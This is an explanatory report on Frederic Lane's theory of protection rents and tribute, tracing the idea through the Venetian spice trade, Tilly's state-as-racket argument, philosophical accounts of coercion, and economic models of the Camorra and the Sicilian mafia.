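# Protection Rents and Violence-Controlling Enterprises: Can Control over Force Be Treated as a Market Good?

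## What are protection rents and violence-controlling enterprises?

A violence-controlling enterprise is an organisation whose main business is controlling violence and charging for protection. The term comes from the American economic historian Frederic C. Lane (1900–1984), who applied it to kings, city-states and feudal lords, whether or not anyone regarded their rule as lawful. "Protection" means a reduction in a person's or firm's exposure to violence or seizure, including by the protector. A lord who takes a payment and then leaves a village alone has supplied protection, even if he was the main danger to it. A protection rent is the extra profit a customer earns by paying less for protection than its competitors do. Lane used these ideas to explain why some trading states of medieval and early modern Europe grew rich, and later writers extended them to mafias, warlords and ancient empires.

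These terms come from economics. Economic rent is income above the minimum that would keep a resource in its present use. For example, a singer who would perform for 100 pounds but receives 1,000 earns a rent of 900. A monopolist is a seller without rivals, who can therefore keep the price above cost. A natural monopoly exists where one supplier can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. A public good benefits everyone within reach, whether or not they pay, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce what is left for others. The usual example is an army that keeps invaders out of a valley. Not all protection is a public good, since a naval escort covers only the ships in its convoy.

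The best-known definition of the state comes from a 1919 lecture by the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined it as the human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Lane's category is wider, because a violence-controlling enterprise needs neither legitimacy nor a complete monopoly. In *Organised Crime, State, and the Legitimate Monopoly of Violence*, Murphy and Vanin explain why such a wide category might be useful. They write that, legitimacy aside, it is easy to see similarities between the behaviour of states and that of organised crime, and that the legitimacy of many states is itself in serious doubt.

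Lane thought that the natural size of a monopoly on force changes with the technique of war. In *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence* (1958), he argued that in much of medieval Europe a ruler who governed more than one province faced disadvantages of scale. By the seventeenth century, a government could hardly defend even one province against outsiders unless its army was strong enough to conquer a national kingdom. In between, as new monopolies took shape, there were periods of competition and higher protection costs. Lane thought that in the age of atomic weapons there was perhaps no natural monopoly smaller than the whole world.

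### From Venetian pepper to a theory of protection

Lane came to this subject as a historian of Renaissance Venice's shipping and shipbuilding industries (Fredona and Reinert 2020, *Italy and the Origins of Capitalism*). Nobody in Venetian trade could overlook violence. A round trip from Venice to Constantinople or Alexandria took six to nine months. The ships carried large armed crews and sailed in convoy under naval protection, and merchants also needed someone to secure their property in foreign ports.

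Lane's 1940 article on the Mediterranean spice trade contains a puzzle that Pietri, Tazdaït and Vahabi (2013) retell in *Empire-building and Price competition*. In the later fifteenth century, Arab merchants carried most of Europe's spices from India to Jeddah, on the Red Sea. The sultan of Egypt charged them heavily for protection, and the price the Venetians paid for the spices at Alexandria had to cover that charge. Then the Portuguese reached India by sailing around Africa. The Venetian banker Gerolamo Priuli predicted in his diary that they would undersell Venice because their route avoided the Egyptian taxes.

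That did not happen. The Portuguese king sent armed ships to stop spices from reaching the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf, and he sold his own at prices above those the Venetians had received before Vasco da Gama's voyage. Priuli had reasoned, as a merchant would, from the lower cost of the new route, but the king saw that a ruler with warships could also raise costs on the old one. Pietri and colleagues conclude that protection costs always determined who handled the spices on their way to Europe. One trade in one century is too little evidence for so broad a conclusion, but it does show that a route with lower tolls need not bring lower prices when one of the sellers commands a fleet.

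Lane developed the idea over the next two decades. The notes to *Force and Enterprise in the Creation of Oceanic Commerce* (1950), his study of violence and business in the first ocean trades, trace it from the spice article through "National Wealth and Protection Costs" (1941) to "The Economic Meaning of War and Protection" (1942), in which he defined tribute. His 1958 essay is the fullest general statement. In 1979 he collected the main papers in a short book, *Profits from Power*. From the first sentence, he limited the book to one source of power, the physical force that some people use, or threaten to use, against others.

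Lane's argument rests on counting protection among the costs of production, alongside freight. A merchant pays for cargo space because pepper sells for more in Venice than in Alexandria, and he gets no enjoyment from the space itself. The same is true of what he pays for guards, convoys and tolls, since pepper that does not arrive earns him nothing. Pietri and colleagues describe protection as the final product of the protector and a factor of production for the trader. They find the same idea in the economist Simon Kuznets, who argued in 1948 that internal peace and external security are a precondition of economic life and give consumers no direct service, so military spending belongs among the intermediate costs.

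Two merchants with equally good ships and equal skill can make very different profits if one pays more for protection. How much this matters depends on how widely the price of protection varies. Bang (2007), in *Trade and Empire*, a study of the Roman economy, argues that before industrialisation it varied more than almost anything else, while technology allowed only small gains in output. He uses this to explain why people so generally regarded war as an efficient way to get rich.

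If protection is a cost, a society that gets the same safety with fewer soldiers has more left over. The historian H. J. Habakkuk pointed out to Lane that this does not always hold, because military spending has often put chronically idle labour and capital to work and raised output. Lane accepted this for particular wars, but answered that over the long run a society that can reach high employment only by arming itself still produces less surplus than one that reaches the same employment with less military spending.

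### Cost, tribute and plunder

The phrase "protection cost" can refer to two different amounts. Here it means what the protector spends on soldiers' and sailors' pay, ships, forts and courts. The amount the customer pays is the price of protection. The two get confused because a merchant counts that price among his own costs.

Lane's 1942 paper, quoted by Pietri and colleagues, defined tribute as "payments in excess of the cost of producing the protection". If P is everything the protector collects and C is what the protection costs to produce, then tribute is P − C. A protector can therefore increase its tribute by charging more or spending less. Bang suggests that imperial Rome spent less. With no serious rival left around the Mediterranean, the emperors kept military costs fairly low for a long time and felt little pressure to pass the savings on. Bang sees the result in the ruins of splendid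 cities across the empire.

In the notes to *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence*, Lane considered several ways to distinguish payment for protection from plunder. One was to count as payment for a service only what people pay for safety from third parties, and as plunder whatever a government takes by threatening to seize property itself. He thought this of little use, because even governments that gave good service used force to collect. Only in parts of the feudal system and of early maritime trade did protectors punish a refusal merely by leaving the refuser exposed to others. One could also count anything above the necessary cost of protection as plunder. Lane did analyse that excess, but he called it tribute.

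Lane reserved "plunder" for demands so large that the victim cannot both keep paying and keep producing. He was willing to call anything less payment for protection, even when it exceeded the cost of protection and the collector enforced it with his own violence. This is a very broad use of the word "payment". Bang describes how the Greek cities on the Black Sea regularly negotiated with invading Thracians and Scythians over how much they would take to go home without plundering the countryside. By Lane's definition, the invaders sold protection as long as the cities could keep farming and trading afterwards.

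Lane called violence productive when it is used to control violence and unproductive when it is used to transfer wealth. He knew this distinction was hard to apply in practice, because the same courts and police restrain robbers and collect taxes, and no budget separates the two activities. He compared the problem to dividing an advertising budget into the part that informs customers and the part that misleads them. He thought the question worth asking was what taxpayers receive in return for their taxes.

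### How a protection rent arises

Unlike tribute, which goes to the seller of protection, a protection rent goes to a buyer and depends on a comparison with other buyers. The reasoning resembles the economist David Ricardo's early nineteenth-century account of farmland. Wheat from good and bad fields sells at the same price, which has to cover the cost of working the worst field whose wheat people still need. The owner of a better field keeps the difference in cost as rent.

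Differences in the cost of protection can create rents just as differences in soil do. For example, merchants from two cities bring pepper to one market, and one city's merchants pay less for protection. As long as buyers want more pepper than those merchants can ship, the price must stay high enough to keep the others in business. All the pepper sells at that price, so the merchants with cheaper protection keep what they save. If they could supply the whole market, competition among them would push the price down and the benefit would go to consumers, as Priuli feared. A protection rent therefore depends on rivals who continue to pay more. A government can create this difference in cost by protecting its own merchants cheaply or by attacking other people's.

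The sociologist Charles Tilly, who likened states to protection rackets, later gave a numerical example of Lane's scheme. It costs a prince 50 million pounds a year to hold off foreign enemies and keep his own subjects in line. He taxes his subjects 75 million for this protection, and the remaining 25 million is his tribute. One merchant among them pays 10 pounds of the taxes and gets secure access to world markets. His foreign competitors each pay their own princes 15 pounds for the same access, so he earns a protection rent of 5 pounds.

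The two gains can coexist because the merchant can still do better than his rivals even when his prince overcharges him by a wide margin. Tilly credited the merchant's advantage to his prince's greater efficiency, but the figures are also consistent with foreign princes running their armies just as cheaply and taking more tribute.

Suppose the prince cuts taxes by a fifth, to 60 million, while the cost of protection stays the same and everyone's share of the taxes falls in proportion. His tribute drops to 10 million, the merchant now pays 8 pounds, and the merchant's protection rent rises to 7. If taxes instead stay at 75 million and the foreign princes lower their charge from 15 pounds to 10, the merchant's protection rent disappears, although he still pays 10 pounds and his prince still collects 25 million in tribute.

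Neither amount measures whether the protection was worth having. That depends on the surplus from protection, which is the value it adds over its cost. If the prince's subjects would lose 100 million a year without him, the surplus is 50 million, and he and his subjects each get 25 million. If they would lose only 60 million, the surplus is 10 million, but he still takes 25 million, leaving his subjects 15 million worse off than they would be without him. An ordinary shopkeeper could not do this, because customers would not buy.

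### Two meanings of "protection rent"

Many later authors use "protection rent" in a sense opposite to Lane's, to mean the protector's takings, which Lane called tribute. They do so because economists ordinarily count a monopolist's profit as a rent, and the economic historian Douglass North used the word in that way for profits from violence in 1981. Bang combines the terms, calling the protector's profit "political tribute and rent". Edward Ames and Richard Rapp used the blunter word "extortion" in a 1977 study of taxation. Even the publisher's description of *Profits from Power* defines protection rent differently, as the cost of protecting economic activity, which matches neither Lane's meaning nor the later one.

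Pietri and colleagues try to resolve this by distinguishing two kinds of protection rent. "Absolute protection rent" is the seller's gain, the price of protection less its average cost. "Differential protection rent" is the buyer's gain, the higher price that merchants pay elsewhere less the lower price at home. They present the distinction as new, but apart from the labels it is very close to Lane's distinction between tribute and protection rent. They also hold that the absolute rent approaches zero when the differential rent is at its greatest. This is true if costs and foreign prices stay fixed, but in Tilly's example they can change, and a foreign prince's greed can increase a merchant's protection rent while the merchant's own prince gives up nothing.

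The rest of this report uses Lane's terms because they give different names to incomes that go to different people. "Tribute" means what the protector collects above the cost of protection, and "protection rent" means the customer's advantage over competitors who pay more for protection. This report uses "tribute" for the protector's profit even where a later author calls it "protection rent."

Some real cases fit more than one of these terms. In Portugal a royal company managed the pepper trade, so the crown was both protector and merchant, and nobody can say with confidence how much of its profit was tribute and how much was protection rent. Lane noted that no sharp line divided the men who grew rich as subcontractors of government from those who traded on political privileges.

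### What the definitions leave open

Lane's scheme borrows its terms from ordinary trade, and they may not fit. The most basic doubt is whether the subjects' payment is a "price", because if it isn't, "tribute" is only a polite word for theft. The subjects in Tilly's example cannot decline the service, and the dangers they pay to escape may include the prince's own soldiers. Lane defended the idea of a "forced sale" against this objection, while Tilly thought that a protector who creates the danger should be called a racketeer.

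Another difficulty is that competition between protectors may not lower prices as it does between bakers. Protectors may fight each other, and their customers may pay for both armies. Pietri and colleagues believe that rulers did sometimes compete on price, above all for merchants, who could take their business elsewhere. They contrast this with the view of the economists Kai Konrad and Stergios Skaperdas that private protectors typically compete "with their means of violence over turf", while peasants are tied to the land and unable to choose. Much depends on exit, the ability of the protected to leave for another protector or hide from their current one.

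The prince, the guards he hires, the merchants who use the protected routes, and the enterprise's owner, if that is not the prince, all have a claim on the surplus. Venice and Portugal both sent warships to defend a trade in pepper. Venice's leading merchants sat in the government and used it to keep their own protection cheap. Private merchants had little influence in Lisbon, and the king kept as much of the surplus as he could.

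## Is a payment made under threat a purchase?

Lane's terms imply that people who pay a protector are buying something. A critic can object that a buyer must be free to decline and keep what she had. People who pay a prince or a gang lack that freedom, because the prince or gang will punish them if they refuse. The critic concludes that they are buying nothing, and that their payment is no more a price than money taken by a thief.

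When a shopper pays 20 pounds for a coat, an economist can infer that the coat is worth at least 20 pounds to her, since she could have kept the money. Nobody draws that inference from a ransom. Vanderslice (2021), in *Orthodox Economics and the Economics of Harm*, argues that mainstream economics has an adequate concept of income earned by benefiting others but not of income gained by harming them. If so, calling a tax a "price" assumes mutual benefit without proving it.

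Some older writers would have rejected the critic's first step. Thomas Hobbes held that agreements extorted by fear are valid, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* attributes a related view to Thomas Aquinas, that people who act out of fear of violence still act voluntarily. On this view, a traveller who gives up his purse to save his life has made a sensible choice. The critic can accept this and still object that the traveller would be killed for refusing, whereas a shopper who decides not to buy is no worse off than when she came in.

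### Lane's replies

Lane addressed the objection in a long note to *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence*. He first argued that force is a matter of degree. Some people must pay a protector or die, but people who depend on a single supplier of water face the same choice, as do many buyers of food in a severe famine. Some patients have little choice about the doctor's fee. Lane conceded that such extreme cases may arise more often with protection than with water or medicine, but added that people who paid for protection very often had milder alternatives.

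Lane also considered whether protection is too hard to divide to be sold. A household short of money can use less water, but it cannot easily buy part of an army's protection. Lane answered that many ordinary services are just as hard to divide, and mentioned the fees charged by the only hospital within reach. Protection can also vary in how long it lasts, how much ground it covers, how far it lowers a risk, and how many activities it extends to.

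His next reply was that economists already talked this way about labour. The German economist Walter Eucken had described the lord of a manor in eastern Germany as a monopsonist, or sole buyer, of his servile labourers' work. They had no livelihood unless they took the wage he offered, so this too was a forced sale, though here the buyer used the force. This is the weakest of the replies, because anyone who objects to calling a tax a purchase can object to calling serfdom a sale for the same reason.

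The last reply is about resistance. Taxpayers in Ptolemaic and Roman Egypt fled into the desert, serfs ran away to towns where they could hide for a year and a day, and American moonshiners shot at revenue officers. Smuggling limited what a king could charge near his borders, so a salt tax could be higher in the middle of a kingdom than at its edge. Murphy and Vanin cite a much larger case from James Scott's work on the peoples of Zomia, a vast region of South-East Asia. Many of them had gone there to escape taxes, conscription and forced labour, and they developed customs that made it hard for a state to absorb them or for a new one to form.

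The salt tax is the best evidence Lane offered, because it shows that a forced payment, like a price, falls where the payer has an alternative. That is a good reason to study such payments using economics, but it does not show that the payers got anything worth having, since a highwayman will also demand less from travellers who can easily turn back.

### The well in the desert

Lane's comparison with water misses an obvious difference. The owner of a well did not make the traveller thirsty, and the traveller would still need a drink if the owner and his well vanished. The highwayman creates the danger he is paid to remove, so without him the traveller would keep both his money and his life.

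The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *Hayek's Response to Hamowy's Critique*, drew the line at much the same place. He argued that a seller who adds to a buyer's choices normally does not coerce the buyer, however high the price, because the buyer is better off than he would be without the seller. Hayek made an exception for someone who gains control of an oasis's whole water supply and uses it to demand unusual services from people who would die without the water. He admitted that the exact distinction was hard to state.

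In *Hamowy’s Critique of Hayek’s Concept of Freedom*, Hamowy challenged Hayek with the case of a guest who cares desperately about social prestige and whose host will invite him only if he promises to wash all the silver and china afterwards. Hamowy thought that Hayek's definition made this coercive, even though it looks like an ordinary bargain. A libertarian essay in Mises Daily treats Hayek's oasis exception as a plain mistake. Hayek had agreed that a famous painter who charges a very high fee coerces nobody, and the essay argues that there is no reason to judge the owner of the spring differently.

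Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), a philosophical paper on whether a job offer can be coercive, suggests a way to resolve the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with a destitute person on an island who is offered work for a bare living. If the employer merely found her there, the proposal is an offer, though perhaps an exploitative one. If the employer has been stopping anyone from building boats, Zimmerman counts the proposal as coercive, because without that interference she could have left for something better.

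The same distinction applies to water. Someone who digs a well in dry ground gives travellers water they would otherwise lack, while someone who posts armed men around a natural spring charges them for water they could have drunk for free. The second is much closer to the prince. Lane's runaways, too, have an alternative to paying only to the extent that the protector fails to prevent their flight. A lord who hunts down fugitive serfs removes that alternative, as the employer does with the boats.

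The philosopher Joan McGregor gives less weight to the cause of the need. She defines coercion in a market as the use of greatly superior bargaining power. The weaker party has nowhere else to turn, and the stronger takes advantage of his power to decide whether she suffers some serious evil. By this standard, even a man who dug his own well can coerce a thirsty traveller. This restores Lane's parallel between paying a tax and buying water, but it hardly helps him, because it makes the sale of water look coercive when he wanted taxes to look more like ordinary purchases.

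### Three lines between payment and plunder

Suppose a village grows grain worth 100 a year and raiders take 20 of it. A lord spends 10 keeping the raiders out and charges the village 50. If the village refuses to pay, he lets the raiders in and burns crops worth another 50.

The village will pay, because paying leaves it with 50 and refusing leaves it with 30. It would even pay 69. But if the lord did not exist, it would have 80, so his defence against the raiders is worth at most 20 to it. In general, if V is the value of protection against other people and D is the damage that the protector will do to a refuser, a payer will give up to V + D. The owner of the dug well does no damage to people who refuse to buy, so his customers' payments are some evidence of how much they value water. For the lord's village, D is 50, so its payment mostly reflects the damage he could do by burning.

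Lane's three ways of telling payment from plunder divide the lord's 50 differently. The first depends on whose threat makes people pay. The lord backs the whole charge with his own threat to burn crops, so all 50 is plunder. The second counts only the necessary cost of protection, here 10, as payment, which leaves 40 as plunder. The third depends on what the village needs to carry on. If food and seed take 40, the village can give up 60 every year and still sow its fields, so none of the 50 is plunder.

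Lane chose the last test, whether the village can carry on, because the test of whose threat it is would count nearly every government as a plunderer, and the excess over cost was already called tribute. Calling that excess plunder would also count any night watchman with a comfortable profit margin as a plunderer. Lane did not argue for this choice at length and presented it as a preference about how to use the word "plunder".

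The choice is practical for a historian because records may show whether peasants went on planting even when they contain no reliable evidence of a lord's necessary costs, and still less of whether the peasants paid willingly. It also separates takings that a society can live with for centuries from takings that ruin it. But whether a levy counts as plunder then depends on the victim's wealth. A levy of 50 is payment from this village but plunder from a neighbour that grows only 80. And a lord who took exactly 60 every year, leaving the villagers just enough to feed themselves and plant again, would never plunder anyone in Lane's sense.

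### Who controls the danger?

Tilly distinguished protectors by how much control they have over the danger. A racketeer creates a threat and then charges for reducing it. A legitimate protector supplies protection that people need and has little control over whether the danger appears. His claim to legitimacy is stronger if he charges no more than his competitors. Tilly thought that governments often fail this test because they provoke or invent threats of foreign war, and because their own repression and taxation are often the greatest danger to their citizens' livelihoods.

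Under this test, the same person can be both a protector and a racketeer. Tilly remarked that a neighbourhood mobster may really be a brothel's best guarantee against trouble from the police. The lord in the example is a protector with respect to the raiders' 20 and a racketeer with respect to the 50 he would burn himself. This matches the split between V and D, which Lane's third criterion ignores.

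Tilly's test works less well when many people create the danger together. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2002), in *Plunder & Protection Inc*, describe weak states in which plunderers and private protectors both take from producers. When the Cold War ended, armies released many men who were good at violence and had no civilian jobs to go to. Each man who entered this market could make the others more profitable, since more plunder means more demand for protection. A protector in such a market may never have attacked anyone and may have no control over those who do. He passes Tilly's test, although he profits from a danger that his trade as a whole sustains. Similarly, an AI company might sell defences against attacks that its industry as a whole had made easier.

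### Threats, offers and the baseline

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the question its modern form in his 1969 essay "Coercion". Roughly, one person coerces another out of doing something when he intends to prevent it, credibly announces a consequence that would make doing it worse for her than not doing it, and she refrains partly for that reason. In the case of a tax, she refrains from keeping her money.

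Taken strictly, the account does not count some of the worst things protectors do as coercion. On this account, soldiers who carry off grain without making a proposal do not coerce anybody, and a lord who burns a village for defying him has not coerced it, because it did not comply. Other philosophers have disputed both conclusions. In any case, outright seizure is the hardest to describe as a sale, because the victim decides nothing.

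Threats and offers can have the same wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company selling a cure. To tell them apart, one compares the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, the situation she would otherwise be in. If that outcome is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. A robber's victim who keeps her money gets hurt, when normally she would have kept it and been unharmed, so she has received a threat. A customer who declines a package holiday is no worse off than before, so she has received an offer.

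The answer then depends on the baseline, which Nozick described as the normal or expected course of events. Kiener, in *Coercion*, distinguishes a statistical baseline, which is what usually happens, from a moral baseline, which is what ought to happen. Nozick had seen that the two can differ. In his example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning promises one day to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the owner owes another human being.

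Raiders can exploit the same ambiguity. If they have burned a village's fields every autumn and now propose to stop for a fee, refusing leaves the village no worse off than it expected to be. Measured against the statistical baseline, their proposal counts as an offer, and it looks good because of their own years of violence.

Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which for the slave is the moral one. He also imagined a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for 20 dollars and now demands a disagreeable task as well. The addict prefers his usual deal to having no supplier, so the usual deal is the baseline and the new demand is a threat. Critics disliked letting the recipient's preferences set the baseline. Michael Gorr went further than Nozick and wanted preferences to govern every case, but then a customer who would like free electricity could complain of coercion whenever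 the company threatened to cut her off for not paying.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer used the moral baseline in all cases. In his view, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and it coerces her if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. This explains why an employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" coerces his employee and one who says "do your work or I will fire you" does not. It also fits the common belief that a coerced promise does not bind, since on this account the person who extracts it has done wrong.

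Zimmerman objected that such accounts replace a question about freedom with one about rights. Socialists and defenders of the free market have long argued over whether wage labour is coercive, and both sides believed they were arguing about freedom. If coercion means violating rights, they must first settle who has a right to what, and after that they have no reason to ask about coercion. Taxes raise the same problem. Kiener adds the case of a police officer who tells an armed man to drop his gun or be shot. The officer may be entitled to do this, yet it seems odd to deny that he is coercing the man, and political philosophers often call the state's use of force coercion whether or not they think it is morally justified.

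Zimmerman's own baseline is what the person could have done if the other party had not interfered, rather than habit or duty. By this measure, a highwayman's demand is a threat even if he has never met the traveller before. The raiders' proposal is also a threat, since without them the village would keep its harvest. The same baseline resolves a puzzle raised by Harry Frankfurt. If the baseline were whatever a seller normally does, a shopkeeper would threaten his customers every time he raised a price. Zimmerman replied that the new price is merely unattractive if customers can get a better one elsewhere. This is a good answer for shopkeepers, but it does little to settle the case of a prince who raises his charge when his subjects cannot turn to another prince.

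### Four cases

The tests are easier to compare when applied to the same four cases. A bandit stops a carter on a normally safe road and takes a day's earnings, but leaves him his horse. A gang charges shops more than its costs but no more than they can afford, smashes the windows of those who refuse, and keeps other gangs away. A private guard charges what his work costs and does nothing for people who don't pay, which leaves them exposed to thieves. An elected government raises a tax that just covers the necessary cost of its police and army, and seizes the property of people who won't pay.

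| Test | Bandit | Gang | Guard | Elected government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane's first: whose threat makes people pay? | Plunder | Plunder | Payment | Plunder |
| Lane's second: does the charge exceed necessary cost? | Plunder | Payment up to cost, plunder above it | Payment | Payment |
| Lane's third: can the payer keep paying and producing? | Payment | Payment | Payment | Payment |
| Tilly: does the protector control the danger? | Racketeer | Racketeer for its own violence, protector against other gangs | Protector | Protector, except against dangers it creates or invents |
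| Statistical baseline | Threat | Threat | Offer | Threat |
| Moral baseline | Threat | Threat | Offer | No threat if people owe the tax |

Only the guard's proposal is classified the same way under every baseline, and even that depends on the details. Suppose he is a police officer on a public salary who wants cash before he will answer a call. If the police in his town usually ignore calls, his proposal is still an offer under the statistical baseline, but it is a threat under the moral baseline because he already owes the caller his help.

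The bandit fails every test except the one Lane adopted. If he had taken the horse, he would have failed that one too, because the carter could not have kept working. It is hard to accept that a robbery becomes a payment for protection because the robber showed restraint. This is the clearest sign that Lane's third criterion concerns production and does not settle whether the payment was a purchase.

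In the gang's case, the two tests that divide its takings are more informative than those that give a single answer, but they require facts that are hard to get. The shopkeeper pays one sum, so to learn how much of it buys safety from other gangs, a researcher would have to know what happens to similar shops on streets where this gang does not operate.

The criteria differ most over the government's tax. Lane's first criterion and the statistical baseline group it with the bandit's demand, while the moral baseline does not if the citizens owe the money. An election matters here only if it helps to create that debt, and not everyone who pays will have voted for the winner. Even a citizen who owes her tax is not buying anything when she pays it, just as a man repaying a loan is not making a purchase. Because she cannot refuse to pay, her payment does not show that the police and the army are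 worth what they cost her. An economist who wants to know whether she gained has to find out what she would have lost without them.

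## What do buyers get from private protectors?

Most taxpayers have never lived without a government, so it is hard to find out what they would lose without one. Some customers of private protectors, however, have done business both with and without protection and can compare the two. In 1863, a coachman in Naples complained that he had just bought a useless horse that slipped on slopes. Previously, a member of the Camorra, the Neapolitan counterpart of the Sicilian mafia, had watched over sales in the horse market and taken a tip from both buyer and seller. The coachman called this man a great gentleman, but had bought the horse without his help because he was now in jail.

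In *Mafia*, an essay first published in 1988, the Italian sociologist Diego Gambetta (2000) used this complaint to argue that some people pay mafiosi willingly and get something for their money. He later extended the idea to the whole organisation in *The Sicilian Mafia* (Gambetta 1993), which describes the mafia as an industry that produces, promotes and sells private protection in a society where people have little trust in each other.

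Skaperdas (2001), in *The political economy of organized crime*, quotes a list of the mafia's customers that runs from landowners and doctors to smugglers and purse snatchers. Skaperdas also draws on Peter Reuter's research on the American Mafia, which by the 1960s had mostly stopped running illegal betting and lending itself and instead sold services to the people who did. A bookmaker made regular payments to a mafioso, who kept other gangsters from extorting money from him and made customers pay their gambling debts. Bookmakers fit Gambetta's thesis well because they cannot sue, a problem that mafiosi did not create.

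### A guarantee in the horse market

Fear of being cheated can stop a trade that would benefit both sides. Suppose a good horse is worth 100 to a buyer and 70 to its owner, while a bad horse is worth only 20 to a buyer. Buyers cannot tell them apart, and half the horses in the district are bad. A buyer will pay at most 60, the average value, and nobody will sell a good horse for that, so only bad horses come to market.

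A mafioso can make the sale possible if he can guarantee that the horse is good. The buyer and seller agree on a price of 85 and tip him 5 each, and each ends up 10 better off. The coachman did not explain how the guarantee worked. Gambetta presumes that the mafioso's reputation for toughness deterred sellers from selling bad horses as good ones to people under his protection.

When there are several sellers, the seller's tip may also pay the mafioso for steering the customer away from competitors. Gambetta asks why the mafioso does not guarantee every seller and let buyers choose. One reason is that sellers could then benefit from the market's good name without paying for it. Another is that the mafioso could not check every sale, and a single bad horse might ruin his reputation. The mafioso also wants the buyer to credit him for the good deal, since a buyer who credited the seller's honesty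 might come back without a guarantor.

Trust therefore becomes a positional good, which one person can enjoy only if others go without. Sellers whom the mafioso does not recommend gain little by bringing better horses or cutting their prices. They need their own protector or must become mafiosi themselves.

### Why the guarantor gains from distrust

A year earlier, the same camorrista had helped the coachman sell a blind horse as a sound one. He may have been doing a regular customer a favour at a stranger's expense. Gambetta also suggests that the fraud served to remind everyone what happens to people who buy without protection. On this view, a mafioso has an interest in "regulated injections of distrust into the market".

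In the example of the good horse, a buyer and seller who trusted each other would keep the 10 that they pay in tips, and the mafioso would earn nothing. He therefore needs enough fraud in the market that people are afraid to trade without his guarantee, though enough sales must be honest for the guarantee to be worth buying. The coachman's story fits this account but can't confirm it, because nobody recorded why the camorrista helped sell the blind horse.

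Courts threaten a mafioso's income much as honest sellers do. Skaperdas argues that a mafia may actively discourage people from using the legal system, even over lawful matters, because courts challenge its authority and give people less reason to need it. This makes some of the evidence that the mafia provides a service ambiguous. Curtis Milhaupt and Mark West found that over twenty-five years, membership of the yakuza, Japan's crime syndicates, tended to be higher when people filed fewer civil cases. The yakuza may have been settling disputes that the courts handled badly, but the same pattern would appear if they had frightened people away from court.

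A protector does not always lose power when people leave. In Lane's account, taxpayers who fled limited what a ruler could charge. But Gambetta thinks emigration from southern Italy helped the mafia, because the people who disliked it most were the most likely to leave, and those who stayed resisted less.

Another problem is that a buyer can ask a mafioso to enforce a bargain with a horse dealer, but has nobody to enforce his bargain with the mafioso. Skaperdas regards this as the peculiarity of protection. He thinks small groups of residents or shopkeepers who know each other may be able to organize their own patrols against common thieves, but he does not expect them to fight heavily armed gangsters like Al Capone's.

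### Sending the thief next door

Unlike most goods, protection against theft can leave the buyer's neighbours worse off, because it shifts the risk to them. Suppose there are ten farms, each with an ox worth 100, and one thief who takes one ox a year. He picks at random among the unguarded farms, or among all ten if every farm is guarded. With no guards, each farmer has a one in ten chance of losing his ox, so a guard is worth 10 to the first farmer who hires one. Once eight farmers have guards, the other two each face an even chance of a loss, and a guard is worth 50 to either of them. If nine have guards, the last farmer is certain to lose his ox. A guard would cut his risk to one in ten, so it is worth 90 to him.

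When one farmer hires a guard, the others have more reason to hire one too. If a guard costs 8 a year, every farmer will hire one whatever the rest do. The ten farmers then spend 80 a year in total, and the thief still takes one ox. All ten would be better off if nobody had hired a guard, but no single farmer gains by dismissing his.

Bandiera (2002), in *Land Reform, the Market for Protection and the Origins of the Sicilian Mafia*, illustrates this spillover with car alarms, which push thieves towards cars without them. The spillover bears on whether people buy protection freely, because a landowner might ask a mafioso for help without being threatened by him and still be worse off than if the mafioso had never sold protection to anybody.

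One buyer's protection can also make his neighbors safer. Skaperdas points out that a man who already guards one home can guard the next at little extra cost, and that a patrol that catches thieves protects the whole street. In a model by the economist Herschel Grossman, robbers succeed less often as total spending on protection rises. Individuals therefore buy too little protection, whereas Bandiera's landowners buy too much. Which model applies depends on whether a guard reduces the number of thefts or only shifts them to other targets.

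Bandiera worked out what a mafia could earn when thieves kept away from one owner rob another instead. Suppose the land yields 100 a year, shared equally among its owners, and the mafia can keep 80 of this safe. Thieves take everything from any owner the mafia does not protect. Each owner offers the mafia a payment that depends on which other owners it protects. With two owners, each has an income of 50 and, before paying the mafia, keeps 40 of it if both are protected. If only one is protected, he keeps all 50 and the thieves rob his neighbour. Each owner would therefore pay 10 extra to have the other excluded, so each has to pay 10 to be included, and the mafia collects 20.

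With n owners, a total income of Y and a share s that the mafia can protect, the mafia collects (n − 1)(1 − s)Y, up to a ceiling of sY. In this example, it collects 40 from three owners, 60 from four, and 80 from five or more, which is all the income it protects. Bandiera sets the cost of protection at zero, so in Lane's terms the whole sum is tribute.

A single owner pays nothing in this model, because no other customer is bidding for the mafia's protection. This result depends on the owners making the offers. Bandiera writes that little would change if the mafia set the price, but a mafioso who could make a lone landowner a take-it-or-leave-it demand would almost certainly ask for payment.

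In the model, the mafia also has a reason to tolerate theft. If it kept all the land safe, no owner would gain from a neighbour's exclusion, and owners would stop bidding. Bandiera calculates that the mafia earns most when it protects (n − 1)/n of the land, where n is the number of owners. This is 80 per cent with five owners and 90 per cent with ten. The mafia would leave the rest exposed even if full protection cost nothing, and it might commission some thefts itself.

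### Who called in the Sicilian mafia?

Sicily abolished feudalism in 1812. Over the next half-century the number of large landowners rose from about 2,000 to 20,000, according to the historian Denis Mack Smith. The barons had kept private armies, and their guards were now free to work for anyone. Banditry grew, and the mounted companies that policed the countryside usually had fewer than 350 men for the whole island. Many of these men were former bandits who colluded with their old associates.

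An estate manager told the anthropologist Anton Blok that cattle thieves had been active everywhere, but the robberies stopped when the estate hired a mafioso as its guard. The guard drew a yearly salary and rarely inspected the farm, since it was enough to let people know that he was protecting it. The manager got the protection he paid for, but it is harder to say whether the guard deterred thieves or just called off ones he was working with. *Economic Origins of the Sicilian Mafia* (Pavlov and Sardell, 2021) cites Blok's view that local bandits could not have stolen cattle without the mafia's help, and that mafiosi took a share of the proceeds.

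To test her model, Bandiera used an 1881 parliamentary survey of seventy towns in western Sicily. She rated mafia activity in each town from 0 to 3, based on prosecutors' reports. Favara, where the prosecutor wrote that "the mafia rules as a king", got a 3. She took the size of landholdings from interviews with mayors. The mafia was clearly active in 28 of the 55 towns where small or medium holdings prevailed, but in only 3 of the 15 where large estates did.

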